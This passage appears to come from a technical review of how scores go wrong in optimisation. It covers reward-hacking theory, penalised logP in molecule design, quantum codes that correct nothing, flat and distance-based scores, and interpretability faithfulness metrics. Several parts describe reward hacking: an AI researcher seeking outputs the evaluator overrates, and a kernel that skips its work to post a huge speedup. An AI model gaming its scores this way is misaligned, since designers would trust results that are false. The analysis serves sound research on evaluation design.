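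Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In an automated search, the other agent could be an AI system that does the research and whose runs continue only if they score well. It might look for outputs that the evaluator overrates rather than for better solutions. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

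### Scores that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out harm altogether. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes a series of actions and receives rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy makes some choices at random. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

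J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy score and a true reward form an unhackable pair if switching to a policy with a higher score can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Rewards in the score | Hackable? |
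|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the top row only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected score and true reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true reward of 1. The worse robot now gets the higher score, so the pair has become hackable.

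Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. (They mention only the constant case in their abstract.) The same holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore rises fastest in a single direction. If two reward functions differ in this direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can choose any action probabilities can make that change.

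The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only whether harm is possible. A pair counts as hackable if it misorders any two policies, even if no search would move from one to the other. The definition also counts policies with a low score and an excellent true result. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that its score would give no credit for that. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking.

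The outcome also differs when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has a non-constant, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-constant reward either rises or falls along the line, so two such rewards must rank the policies identically or in reverse. Even with this condition, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designers' score is a safe partner.

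Searches for programs or graphs are closer to the finite case, since they return one candidate from a finite collection, such as all programs up to a certain length. A test that passes exactly the candidates above some level of quality never ranks a worse candidate over a better one, though it can't separate two that pass. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that optimisation produces. The proxy and true rewards can be unhackable on those two even if they rank many other policies differently.

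### The geometry of a falling reward

Two rewards can be hackable and still agree closely enough for optimisation to do no harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when the true reward falls. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

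A simple example of such a polytope is the triangle of possible budgets (a, b), where a and b are at least zero and add up to at most 100. Suppose the score is a and the goal is a + 2b. Starting from (10, 10), the fastest way to raise the score is to increase a alone, which raises the goal from 30 to 110 by the time the search reaches the edge of the triangle at (90, 10). To raise the score further, the search has to follow the edge to (100, 0), which lowers the goal to 100. If the goal is instead 2a + b, the same path raises it from 30 to 190 and then to 200.

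The two goals behave differently because the angle between the score's direction and the goal's is 63° for a + 2b and 27° for 2a + b. In this triangle, a goal that values both a and b falls along the edge whenever that angle is more than 45°.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in general. If the angle is less than 90° and the search starts inside the polytope, the true reward rises until the path meets a face. The path turns at each new face, and the true reward may then begin to fall. The score rises less per unit of movement on later stretches of the path, which makes a fall more likely. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically, so the true reward never falls.

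Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy raises the true reward and then lowers it, using small simulated environments that included grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Because the rewards were random and the environments small, this figure is not an estimate for real tasks, but it shows that optimising an imperfect proxy often does no such damage. The geometry also gives a rule for stopping optimisation early, which prevented every fall but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

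### When maximising the score is safe

A score is safe to maximise if it ranks every candidate exactly as the goal does. For example, adding a constant to the goal leaves the ranking unchanged. Any other increasing function of the goal also works when the search compares single candidates.

Such a function can fail when the search compares averages. Suppose one training method produces a model of quality 0 or 10 with equal probability, another always produces a model of quality 6, and the score is the square of quality. The average scores are 50 and 36, so the search chooses the first method, although its average quality is only 5. For the score to always rank averages as the goal does, it must equal the goal multiplied by a positive constant, plus any constant.

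It is also safe to maximise a score that exactly verifies the whole goal. If the goal is to prove a particular statement, a correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs of that statement, so no amount of selection pressure can produce a false success. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications is similar, because a computer can confirm by algebra that the method is correct and then count the multiplications.

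A verifier can be exact and still check only part of the goal. A proof checker, for example, can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker of final answers gives a sound derivation the same score as a lucky guess with fabricated reasoning. This is harmless if the designers want only the answer, but not if they also want to rely on the reasoning.

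Sometimes a score only needs to match the goal for the best candidates. With λ = 1, the graph score e − λc ranks some illegal graphs above some legal ones, but deleting edges can make an illegal winner legal without lowering its score.

### Does finite evaluation always distort effort?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that no realistic evaluation of a complex task covers everything, and that an optimised AI agent will therefore always neglect what the evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

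In Wang and Huang's model, a piece of work has N qualities and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is less than N. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Quality i has a true weight wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if the weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers,
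- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it omits.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the goal itself, drives the agent's behaviour. The omitted qualities have the lowest weight relative to their true importance, so the agent puts too little effort into them and the work is worse than it could have been.

Given those weights, the proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that the loss is large. Take two equally important qualities, one of them omitted, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort and r = w = 1, the results are:

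| λ | Effort on covered quality | Effort on omitted quality | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 29% |

A search that uses only the score has a λ close to 1. The value may be slightly below 1 if the generator has useful tendencies, such as a language model's tendency to write readable code whether or not readability raises the score.

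The weights are an extra assumption. Wang and Huang's axiom of finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are qualities, and it doesn't restrict how those numbers are computed. A single number equal to the sum of both qualities satisfies the axiom, and an agent that maximises it divides its effort perfectly. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction, but that direction is the right one if the score equals the goal. Wahi also notes that a single score can preserve the whole ranking a task needs. The distortion comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly, however many numbers the evaluator returns. Real evaluators usually leave something out, so the conclusion will often hold, but it doesn't follow from finite evaluation alone.

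The model also assumes that effort spent on one quality leaves less for the others. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, then rewarding accuracy also improves coherence. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but argue that some distortion remains as long as an omitted quality is only partly tied to the covered ones.

Wang and Huang's claim that the distortion grows without bound as agents gain tools is harder to defend. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets grow more slowly, so the share of qualities they cover falls towards zero. In the square-root example with one covered quality and λ = 0.9, however, the loss is 23% with two qualities, 42% with ten, 23% with 100 and only 4% with 1,000. The loss eventually falls because the agent gives each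 omitted quality a small weight, and with enough of them, their combined weight exceeds that of the covered one. The claim does fit a search with λ = 1, which puts everything into the covered quality and loses 90% of the possible total when there are 100 qualities.

Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight for a quality divided by its true weight, to predict problems before deployment. A covered quality with an index above 1 can receive too little effort even when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, although Wang and Huang state that it receives too much. Suppose three qualities are equally important, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation gives the first 1.5 times its true weight, the second 4 times, and the third no weight. Their indices are 1.25, 2.5 and 0.5, and with square-root returns they receive 19%, 78% and 3% of the effort. The first quality gets far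 less than the 33% it should because the second draws effort away from it. A quality's index is therefore informative only when compared with the indices of the other qualities.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, adapts the index into a simpler measure of coverage. The user lists the qualities that matter and labels each test case with the qualities it tests. The library then compares the coverage of each quality with that of the best-covered one. If no test case covers honesty, for example, the library gives honesty the maximum distortion of 1 and reports it as a risk. It can do this only for qualities the user has listed.

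## Scores with no ceiling, with worthless optima, or with no signal of progress

A score can be faulty in how it rises and falls across the possible candidates, as well as in what it measures. An unbounded score has no maximum, so a search can keep raising it long after further increases have stopped being useful. A score has a degenerate optimum if a useless candidate gets the best possible value. A flat score gives many candidates the same value, so the search cannot rank them by how close they are to the goal. Designers can often find these faults before a search starts by working out the scores of extreme, empty or nearly correct candidates.

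### Penalised logP

The best-known unbounded score comes from molecular design. Chemists let a substance spread between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and measure its concentration in each. LogP is the logarithm, to base 10, of the concentration in octanol divided by the concentration in water. It matters for drugs because it affects how a molecule moves through the body, and a common rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth is a logP of no more than 5. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration*, give the version that researchers have long used to test molecule-generating programs:

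penalised logP = logP − synthetic accessibility − ring penalty.

Despite its name, the synthetic accessibility term is larger for molecules that are harder to make. The ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms.

The programs estimate logP instead of measuring it, usually by adding up a fixed contribution from each atom. In the most common estimate, each CH₂ group in a hydrocarbon chain adds about 0.39, however long the chain already is, so the estimated logP is about 4 for a chain of ten carbon atoms, 16 for 40 and 31 for 80. In equal volumes of octanol and water, a logP of 31 would mean 10³¹ molecules in the octanol for each one in the water, or roughly 19,000 tonnes of the 80-carbon chain for a single molecule dissolved in the water. The penalties don't grow to match, because a plain chain has no rings and the synthetic accessibility term can't exceed 10. Many programs rescale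 the three terms before combining them, which changes the size of the scores but not the benefit of a longer chain.

Researchers nevertheless measured progress by the highest penalised logP they could reach. The best of the 250,000 molecules in ZINC, a standard collection of drug-like compounds, scores 4.52. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GCPN, a program that builds molecules atom by atom. GCPN reached 7.98, up from 5.30 for JT-VAE, the previous best system in the paper's comparison. Two years later, Ahn and colleagues' system, GEGL, reached 31.40. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists several more scores.

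| System | Year | Highest score | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT-VAE | 2018 | 5.30 | none |
| GCPN | 2018 | 7.98 | 38 atoms |
| MolDQN | 2019 | 11.8 | limited |
| GEGL | 2020 | 31.40 | 81 characters of chemical notation |
| MARS | 2021 | 45.0 | none |
| Latent Prompt Transformer | 2024 | 38.95 | longest molecule in ZINC |

The length limits differ, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from better methods. Kong and colleagues note that the score increases with the length of the molecule, and they use the task only as a sanity check on their model. GEGL's five independent runs all scored 31.40, as one would expect if the length limit largely determined the result.

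The molecules behind such scores are often implausible. GCPN occasionally produced an iodine-based molecule with an "astonishingly high" score, mostly when You and colleagues weakened the parts of its training that keep its molecules realistic. Iodine contributes the most per atom in the model that estimates logP. They also left a simple hill-climbing program out of their penalised logP results because it mostly found molecules of this kind. GEGL's winning molecule contained a long chain of sulphur atoms, which Ahn and colleagues call unrealistic. They point out that three earlier systems had produced similar chains: one used reinforcement learning, one searched the internal coordinates of a neural network and one was a genetic algorithm. Because such different optimisers produced the same odd structure, the most likely cause is the score they share.

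You et al. blame the estimate of logP, which is unreliable for molecules unlike those used to fit it. This is surely part of the problem, but the score also rewarded the largest logP, when the designers wanted a moderate one. Even with a perfect estimate, a score with no upper limit would favour long hydrocarbon chains over any useful drug, because these chains do dissolve better in oil than in water.

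The same papers also optimise QED, a measure of drug-likeness that runs from 0 to 1. The best molecules in ZINC already score 0.948, as do the best from GCPN, MARS and the Latent Prompt Transformer. A search has little to gain from extreme molecules when the score is nearly at its ceiling, but QED also no longer separates good methods from better ones.

A ceiling doesn't guarantee good molecules either. Ahn and colleagues also ran GEGL on 20 tasks from the GuacaMol benchmark, all scored from 0 to 1, and then counted only the molecules that passed an expert-designed filter for unstable or undesirable structures. On one task, GEGL's score fell from 1.000 to 0.552. The search didn't use the filter, so GEGL wasn't penalised for producing molecules that the filter would reject.

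### A limit on size moves the winner to the limit

An obvious fix is to forbid very large molecules. Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in a diagnostic test in *TRACE*, limiting every search method to molecules with at most 60 non-hydrogen atoms. They started each method from the same 20 molecules, let it evaluate 1,000 in total, and repeated the test five times.

The best molecules from the two leading methods averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms. Across all the molecules these two methods evaluated, the rank correlations between size and score were 0.63 and 0.84. The higher-scoring method, LOL-BO, often produced long water-repelling chains and, in some runs, unusual structures rich in phosphorus. The cap kept the molecules from growing without limit, but both searches still made them about as large as it allowed. With a cap of 40 or 100, the best molecules would probably have been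 about that size.

On penalised logP, LOL-BO reached an average best score of 18.2, against 14.8 for TRACE, the method Muthyala and colleagues designed. The order reversed on six other molecular tasks, where TRACE had the best average rank of seven methods and LOL-BO the worst. Muthyala and colleagues ran LOL-BO with part of it frozen, so these results do not measure the full method's performance. They left penalised logP out of their main results and warn against treating LOL-BO's higher score as a general advantage.

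Searches can also end up at the edge of an allowed region when the limit is on something less visible than size. *Search at the Cost of Sampling* (Fan, Doumont and colleagues, 2026) discusses searches that adjust the numerical input of a generative model, which turns each input into a molecule. The designer must confine the inputs to some range, and the search tends to concentrate at the boundary. Inputs far from the typical ones often produce invalid or low-quality molecules, which screening software can still give spuriously high scores. Fan and colleagues restrict the search to a sphere on which typical inputs lie, which has no outer edge.

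### Ratios and averages

Ratios are another common source of unbounded scores. Suppose a search is trying to speed up 50 kernels, small programs that each carry out one computation on a graphics chip. The speedup of a kernel is its old running time divided by its new one, so it grows without limit as the new time approaches zero. Now suppose one rewritten kernel skips its work and shows a 1,000-fold speedup, while the other 49 are unchanged and show a speedup of 1. The arithmetic mean is

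(1,000 + 49)/50 ≈ 21,

which looks like a spectacular result. The geometric mean, the 50th root of the product of the speedups, is

1,000^(1/50) ≈ 1.15.

A candidate that legitimately makes all 50 kernels 20% faster has a mean speedup of 1.2 by either method. It ranks first by geometric mean but far behind by arithmetic mean.

| Way of combining the speedups | One kernel at 1,000 | One kernel at 1,000,000 | All 50 at 1.2 |
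|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 21 | 20,001 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| Total old time ÷ total new time | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

The geometric mean only slows the growth. If the broken kernel's measured speedup reaches a million, its candidate ranks first again. Comparing total running times works better. If every kernel originally took the same time, skipping one can never raise the overall speedup above 50/49, or about 1.02. But a slow kernel can dominate the total, leaving little reward for improving the quick ones. None of these averages can detect that the kernel skipped its work, which requires checking its output.

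Speedup and negative running time rank any two versions of a single kernel identically, but speedup has no upper limit, while negative running time can't exceed zero. The choice matters only when a designer combines several measurements, because speedup can then outweigh the rest.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns about scores that mix bounded and unbounded metrics. It also advises against multiplying or dividing metrics, because the result can become extremely sensitive to small changes in the denominator. If the score is accuracy divided by time in milliseconds, a program that is 90% accurate and runs in 10 milliseconds scores 0.09, while a program that guesses, with 10% accuracy in 0.1 milliseconds, scores 1.0.

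Google Cloud recommends dividing each metric by its starting value and then adding the results with weights. With accuracy A, running time L and starting values A₀ and L₀, this gives

s = w₁A/A₀ − w₂L/L₀.

Reducing the running time to zero can now add no more than w₂ to the score. But the result still depends on the weights. If both are 1, the accurate starting program scores 0 and the guessing program scores 0.10, so the guessing program wins again. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the starting program wins by 1 to 0.21. An empty program that finishes instantly always scores 0, while the starting program scores w₁ − w₂. Unless accuracy has the larger weight, the empty program therefore scores at least as well as the starting program.

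### Quantum codes that correct no errors

An empty program is a degenerate optimum that is easy to predict. A search for quantum error-correcting codes provides a measured example. The qubits of a quantum computer are easily disturbed, so a code spreads k encoded qubits over a larger number, n, of physical qubits and adds checks that reveal errors. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical qubits that an error must affect to corrupt the encoded information without changing the result of any check. A code can correct any error that affects fewer than d/2 qubits, so a code with d = 12 can correct any error on up to five qubits, while a code with d = 2 can't reliably correct an error on even one. A useful code needs both a high d and a high k.

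Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, had language models edit Python programs that generate codes. In five campaigns totalling about 1,650 iterations, they screened roughly 200,000 candidate codes and spent about $400 on the language models. For comparison, they ran a genetic algorithm that made random changes to the same kind of program, with no language model. Its score was the sum of the highest k it found at each of eight code layouts.

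The largest possible k in this family is n/2, so the highest possible total for the layouts used is 1,080. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 over five runs, within 4% of that maximum. Between them, the runs found codes with k = n/2 at every layout, but all of those codes had d ≤ 2, which means they can't correct even a single error.

The best language-model campaigns scored only 704 on the same measure, even though the first of them used 213,000 evaluations and the genetic algorithm used 14,000. Yet the language-model search found codes with distances of 6 to 12, and the genetic algorithm working on programs did not. Cruz-Benito and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison, since the genetic algorithm got no feedback about distance. The result is better evidence about the score, because it shows that an exact count of encoded qubits, with no noise or bug to exploit, can lead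 a competent search to worthless codes.

A score that includes distance can rank the same codes sensibly. A standard figure of merit is kd²/n. It is 2 for a code of any size with k = n/2 and d = 2, and 12 for the well-known "gross code", which encodes 12 qubits in 144 with a distance of 12.

### When the estimate hides the worthless optimum

The language-model campaigns did take distance into account, but the first three used an estimate because the exact distance takes around ten minutes per code to compute. The faster method, BP-OSD, repeatedly looks for small errors that escape the checks and reports the smallest it finds. If it misses a smaller one, the estimate is too high, but it is never too low.

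Early on, the search converged on a kind of code for which this estimate fails badly. Two polynomials, A and B, determine which qubits each check covers in the first and second halves of the code. If A and B are identical, any check that covers a qubit also covers its partner in the other half, so an error on both partners flips the check's result twice, leaving it unchanged. Cruz-Benito and colleagues prove that every such code with k > 0 has a distance of exactly 2, even though k can be very large. One such code has 144 physical qubits and 72 of these undetectable two-qubit errors, yet BP-OSD still estimated its distance as 14 after 150,000 trials.

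Cruz-Benito and colleagues exposed the problem by recomputing distances exactly with mixed-integer linear programming, which searches for the smallest undetected error and can prove that no smaller one exists. For the codes with identical polynomials, it found the two-qubit error in less than a second. Correcting the distance changes the figure of merit greatly because the distance is squared.

| Physical qubits (n) | Encoded qubits (k) | Estimated d | Exact d | kd²/n from estimate | kd²/n from exact d |
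|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (gross code) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 288 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 288 | 50 | 34 | 8 | 201 | 11.1 |
| 144 | 32 | 14 | 2 | 43.6 | 0.9 |
| 360 | 40 | 24 | 2 | 64 | 0.4 |

The last code's estimated distance was 12 times the true value, so its estimated figure of merit was 144 times the true value. Based on the estimates, the two worthless codes in the table would be several times better than the gross code.

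The overestimates were worst for codes with many encoded qubits (high k) for their size, so a search that favours high k also favours the codes whose distance is most exaggerated. The table's two best-protected codes with modest k have the right distance, and for the gross code every batch of trials gave the same answer. This is the dangerous pattern described earlier, in which poor candidates get large errors. Of the 154 code descriptions from the first three campaigns, 87 belonged to a family whose exact distance was always 2 or 4.

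The designers had anticipated inflated distances, so they trusted an estimate fully if it was at most 1.3√n and discarded it if it was 2√n or more. But this filter relied on the same faulty estimate it was meant to check, and the 360-qubit code passed because its estimated distance of 24 was 1.26√n. The filter would also have discarded the 288-qubit code with 50 encoded qubits, one of the best codes the project found, because its estimated distance of 34 was just above the 2√n limit.

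In the last two campaigns, Cruz-Benito and colleagues computed exact distances, or tighter bounds, for the most promising candidates while the search was running. The code with 50 encoded qubits came from the first of these campaigns. They widened the family of codes at the same time, so the results can't be attributed to better scoring alone. They consider the exact values of k throughout a strength, and these did help the earlier campaigns find recognisable families of codes. But they also say that the objective in those campaigns was effectively based on k alone, as it was when the genetic algorithm arrived at codes with no protection.

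Even with exact distances, one apparent success was worthless. A code with 288 physical qubits, 24 encoded qubits and a distance of 12 looked like the largest in the project's catalogue at that distance, but structural analysis showed that it was two separate gross codes. Combining two copies of a code doubles n and k but leaves d unchanged, so the figure of merit stays at 12. If the score had been the largest k at a distance of 12, with no limit on n, the search could have raised it indefinitely by adding copies.

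### When near misses score nothing

A flat score gives a search no direction rather than a wrong one, so the search finds a good candidate only by luck. Suppose the goal is to guess a ten-digit code. If the score is 1 for the correct code and 0 for anything else, a search needs about five billion guesses on average. If the score is the number of correct digits, which is also highest only for the correct code, the search can change one digit at a time and keep each improvement, and it needs at most 90 changes.

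Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does best when it can climb a smooth score and sometimes struggles without one. In one example, the task is to arrange cylinders so that they touch one another. The natural score counts the contacts and assigns minus infinity to an illegal layout. Using a continuous function of the distances instead guided the search better and made it faster.

The reason is easiest to see with a specific case. Take seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, and suppose the aim is for each to touch all the others, which makes 21 contacts. Two of them touch when the distance between their axes is exactly 2, and they overlap when it is less. Almost no layout chosen at random contains an exact contact, so nearly every legal layout scores 0. Write aᵢⱼ for the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. One continuous alternative is

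s = −Σ(aᵢⱼ − 2)²,

added up over all 21 pairs.

| Layout | Number of contacts | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a gap of 5 | 0 | −525 |
| Every pair has a gap of 0.001 | 0 | −0.000021 |
| 20 pairs touch, one overlaps by 0.001 | −∞ | −0.000001 |
| All 21 pairs touch | 21 | 0 |

The count gives a hopeless layout and a nearly perfect one the same score. It ranks another nearly perfect layout below both because of a tiny overlap that a small adjustment could remove, so the search may discard a good starting point. With the continuous score, moving a cylinder slightly changes the score slightly, showing whether the move helped.

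One drawback of the continuous score is that it can rank a layout with no contacts above one with 20. A layout where 20 pairs touch and the last has a gap of 1 scores −1, while a layout where no pair touches but every gap is 0.2 scores −0.84. This does no harm when all 21 contacts are possible, because both scores then have the same best layouts. If they were not possible and the aim was to get as many contacts as the geometry allowed, a search using the continuous score could settle on a layout full of near misses. Scoring by distance from a target, as the continuous score does, works best when the search can reach the target.

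Google Cloud suggests a way to add detail without changing what counts as the best result. In its example, the search is for a program that wins matches in a tournament. Programs with the same number of wins tie, so the search can't separate a narrow loser from a hopeless one. The suggested score is

s = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible), with w < 1.

The second term never exceeds w, so it can't outweigh a whole win and only separates programs that have won equally often. But with w = 5, a program with two wins and 80% of the points would score 6, while one with three wins and 50% of the points would score 5.5. The search could then raise its score by giving up wins for points. Even a correctly weighted tie-breaker depends on programs with more points being closer to winning. If the search must first pass through programs with fewer points to reach more wins, the tie-breaker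 becomes a deceptive score.

Capping an unbounded score can also make it flat. If a designer replaces logP with the smaller of logP and 5, a chain of 20 carbon atoms and one of 80 both score 5. Lengthening the chain no longer raises the score, but shortening it doesn't either.

A score can vary and still give the language model that reads it almost no signal of progress. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve's language model may not meaningfully distinguish 0.0000001 from 0.00000001, although the first is ten times the second. It recommends rescaling scores to a readable range, such as 0 to 100. Rescaling doesn't change how the selection step ranks candidates, but it makes small improvements easier for the language model to detect.

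## Scoring by distance to a target

A distance score measures how far a candidate is from a stated target. If q(x) is the measured property of candidate x and t is the target value, the simplest distance score is

d(x) = |q(x) − t|.

The search minimises the distance d, whose best possible value is zero. With a target logP of 2, for example, a chain of ten carbon atoms (logP about 4) scores better than a chain of 80 (about 31), whereas the longer chain scores higher on penalised logP.

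A distance-based score works only if the designers know the target before the search begins. A closer candidate must also usually be a better one, as with the touching cylinders when all 21 contacts are possible, and a candidate at distance zero must be one the designers want.

### Two ways to score a circuit

To work out how a language model produces its answers, interpretability researchers treat it as a network of components joined by edges. They look for a circuit, a small set of edges that accounts for one behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is completing "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". To test a circuit, they run the model on this sentence but replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit with those from an altered sentence that has a different answer. If the model still favours "Ann" about as strongly as before, the circuit is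 enough to produce the behaviour.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, turn this into a number called faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the altered sentence's answer. C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every signal comes from the altered sentence. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than the empty circuit, and one with f = 1 has the same m as the full model.

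Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some parts of a model make the right answer less likely. If the full model has m = 4, the empty circuit has m = 0, and a circuit that leaves out those parts has m = 6.4, then f = 1.6.

The benchmark tests each circuit-finding method at many circuit sizes. If Cₖ is the method's circuit containing a fraction k of the model's edges, the two scores are

- performance ratio = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better,
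- circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

Suppose three methods find circuits with the same faithfulness at every size, ignoring the full model itself, for which f is always 1.

| Faithfulness | Performance ratio | Circuit-model distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The ratio prefers the method with f = 1.6, while the distance prefers the one with f = 1.0 and puts 1.6 last.

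Real results differ even more. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for EAP-IG-inputs, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. On the name-completion task with the model Gemma-2, it has a performance ratio of 3.20 and a distance of 0.04. The two scores can't come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 requires a distance of at least 2.2. The circuits with the excellent ratio would therefore have a distance more than three times that of randomly chosen edges, which is 0.69. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark's code selects edges by signed importance for the ratio and by absolute importance for the distance.

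Mueller and colleagues argue that both scores are legitimate. Earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, and sometimes mixed them. Researchers should use the ratio if they want to find the parts of a model that help with a task, since leaving out harmful parts is then a success. If they want to explain everything the model does on the task, they should use the distance, because an account that omits the harmful parts is incomplete. A high ratio is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the circuit behaves like the model.

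### Why squashing a score is different

A designer worried about an unbounded score might squash it into a fixed range, for example with

h(s) = s/(1 + s),

which maps every non-negative score to a value between 0 and 1. The three levels of faithfulness become 0.41, 0.50 and 0.62, and 1.6 still comes first.

The same holds for any strictly increasing function h, because

s(x) > s(y) exactly when h(s(x)) > h(s(y)).

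Some searches use only the order of the scores, such as best-of-n or an evolutionary search that keeps the top ten. Squashing the scores can't change which candidates such a search keeps at the first step. With the same random numbers, those candidates then produce the same next generation, and the same holds at every later step. The whole run is therefore identical, including any exploitation of a fault in the score.

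There are two practical exceptions. A language model that sees the scores in its prompt may respond differently to 0.999 than to 1,000. Rounding can also turn different scores into ties. In standard double precision, the squashing function tanh gives exactly 1 for every score above about 19, including 20 and 1,000.

Scoring candidates by their distance to a target t can rank them differently from scoring them by q. If one candidate has q = t and another has q > t, maximising q favours the second, while minimising |q − t| favours the first. No increasing function of q can rank the first above the second. But the target must be within the range that candidates can reach. If no candidate can exceed t, the distance is t − q, and minimising it is the same as maximising q.

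### When bounding helps

Squashing does matter when a search uses the size of the scores as well as their order, most commonly when it averages them. Suppose one program scores 1,000 on one task and 0 on nine others, while another scores 2 on all ten. Their average scores are 100 and 2. After squashing with s/(1 + s), the averages are 0.10 and 0.67, so the second program now ranks higher.

Some evolutionary searches use fitness-proportional selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. In a population with nine scores of 1 and one of 1,000, the top candidate has a 99% chance of being the next parent. Squashing the scores reduces that chance to 18%, so the other candidates still contribute and an error in a single score does less damage.

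Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model to raise its average reward. The earlier faulty output, which scored a million points, would add 100 to that average if it occurred once in 10,000 draws. With a maximum reward of 1, it would add at most 0.0001. This limit weakens the incentive to produce rare errors but doesn't remove it. If the faulty output still has the highest reward, the policy with the best average is still the one that produces it every time.

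Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, needed a bounded score because they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. Dividing by the gap between m(N) and m(∅) is risky for one question, since the gap can be tiny. On one marketing question, they measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. The full model scored −0.04, the model on the altered question −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, so faithfulness was about 2.2. On another question it was about −1.6. Even averaged over 152 astronomy questions, faithfulness jumped up and down as circuits grew. Their replacement is

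1 − min(|1 − f|, 1),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for any circuit that misses by the full gap or more. It combines a target with a bound: the absolute value changes the ranking, and the cut-off stops a few extreme questions from dominating the average. The cost is that circuits with f = 2.2 and f = −1.6 both score 0, so a search starting from either gets no direction.

### Target ranges

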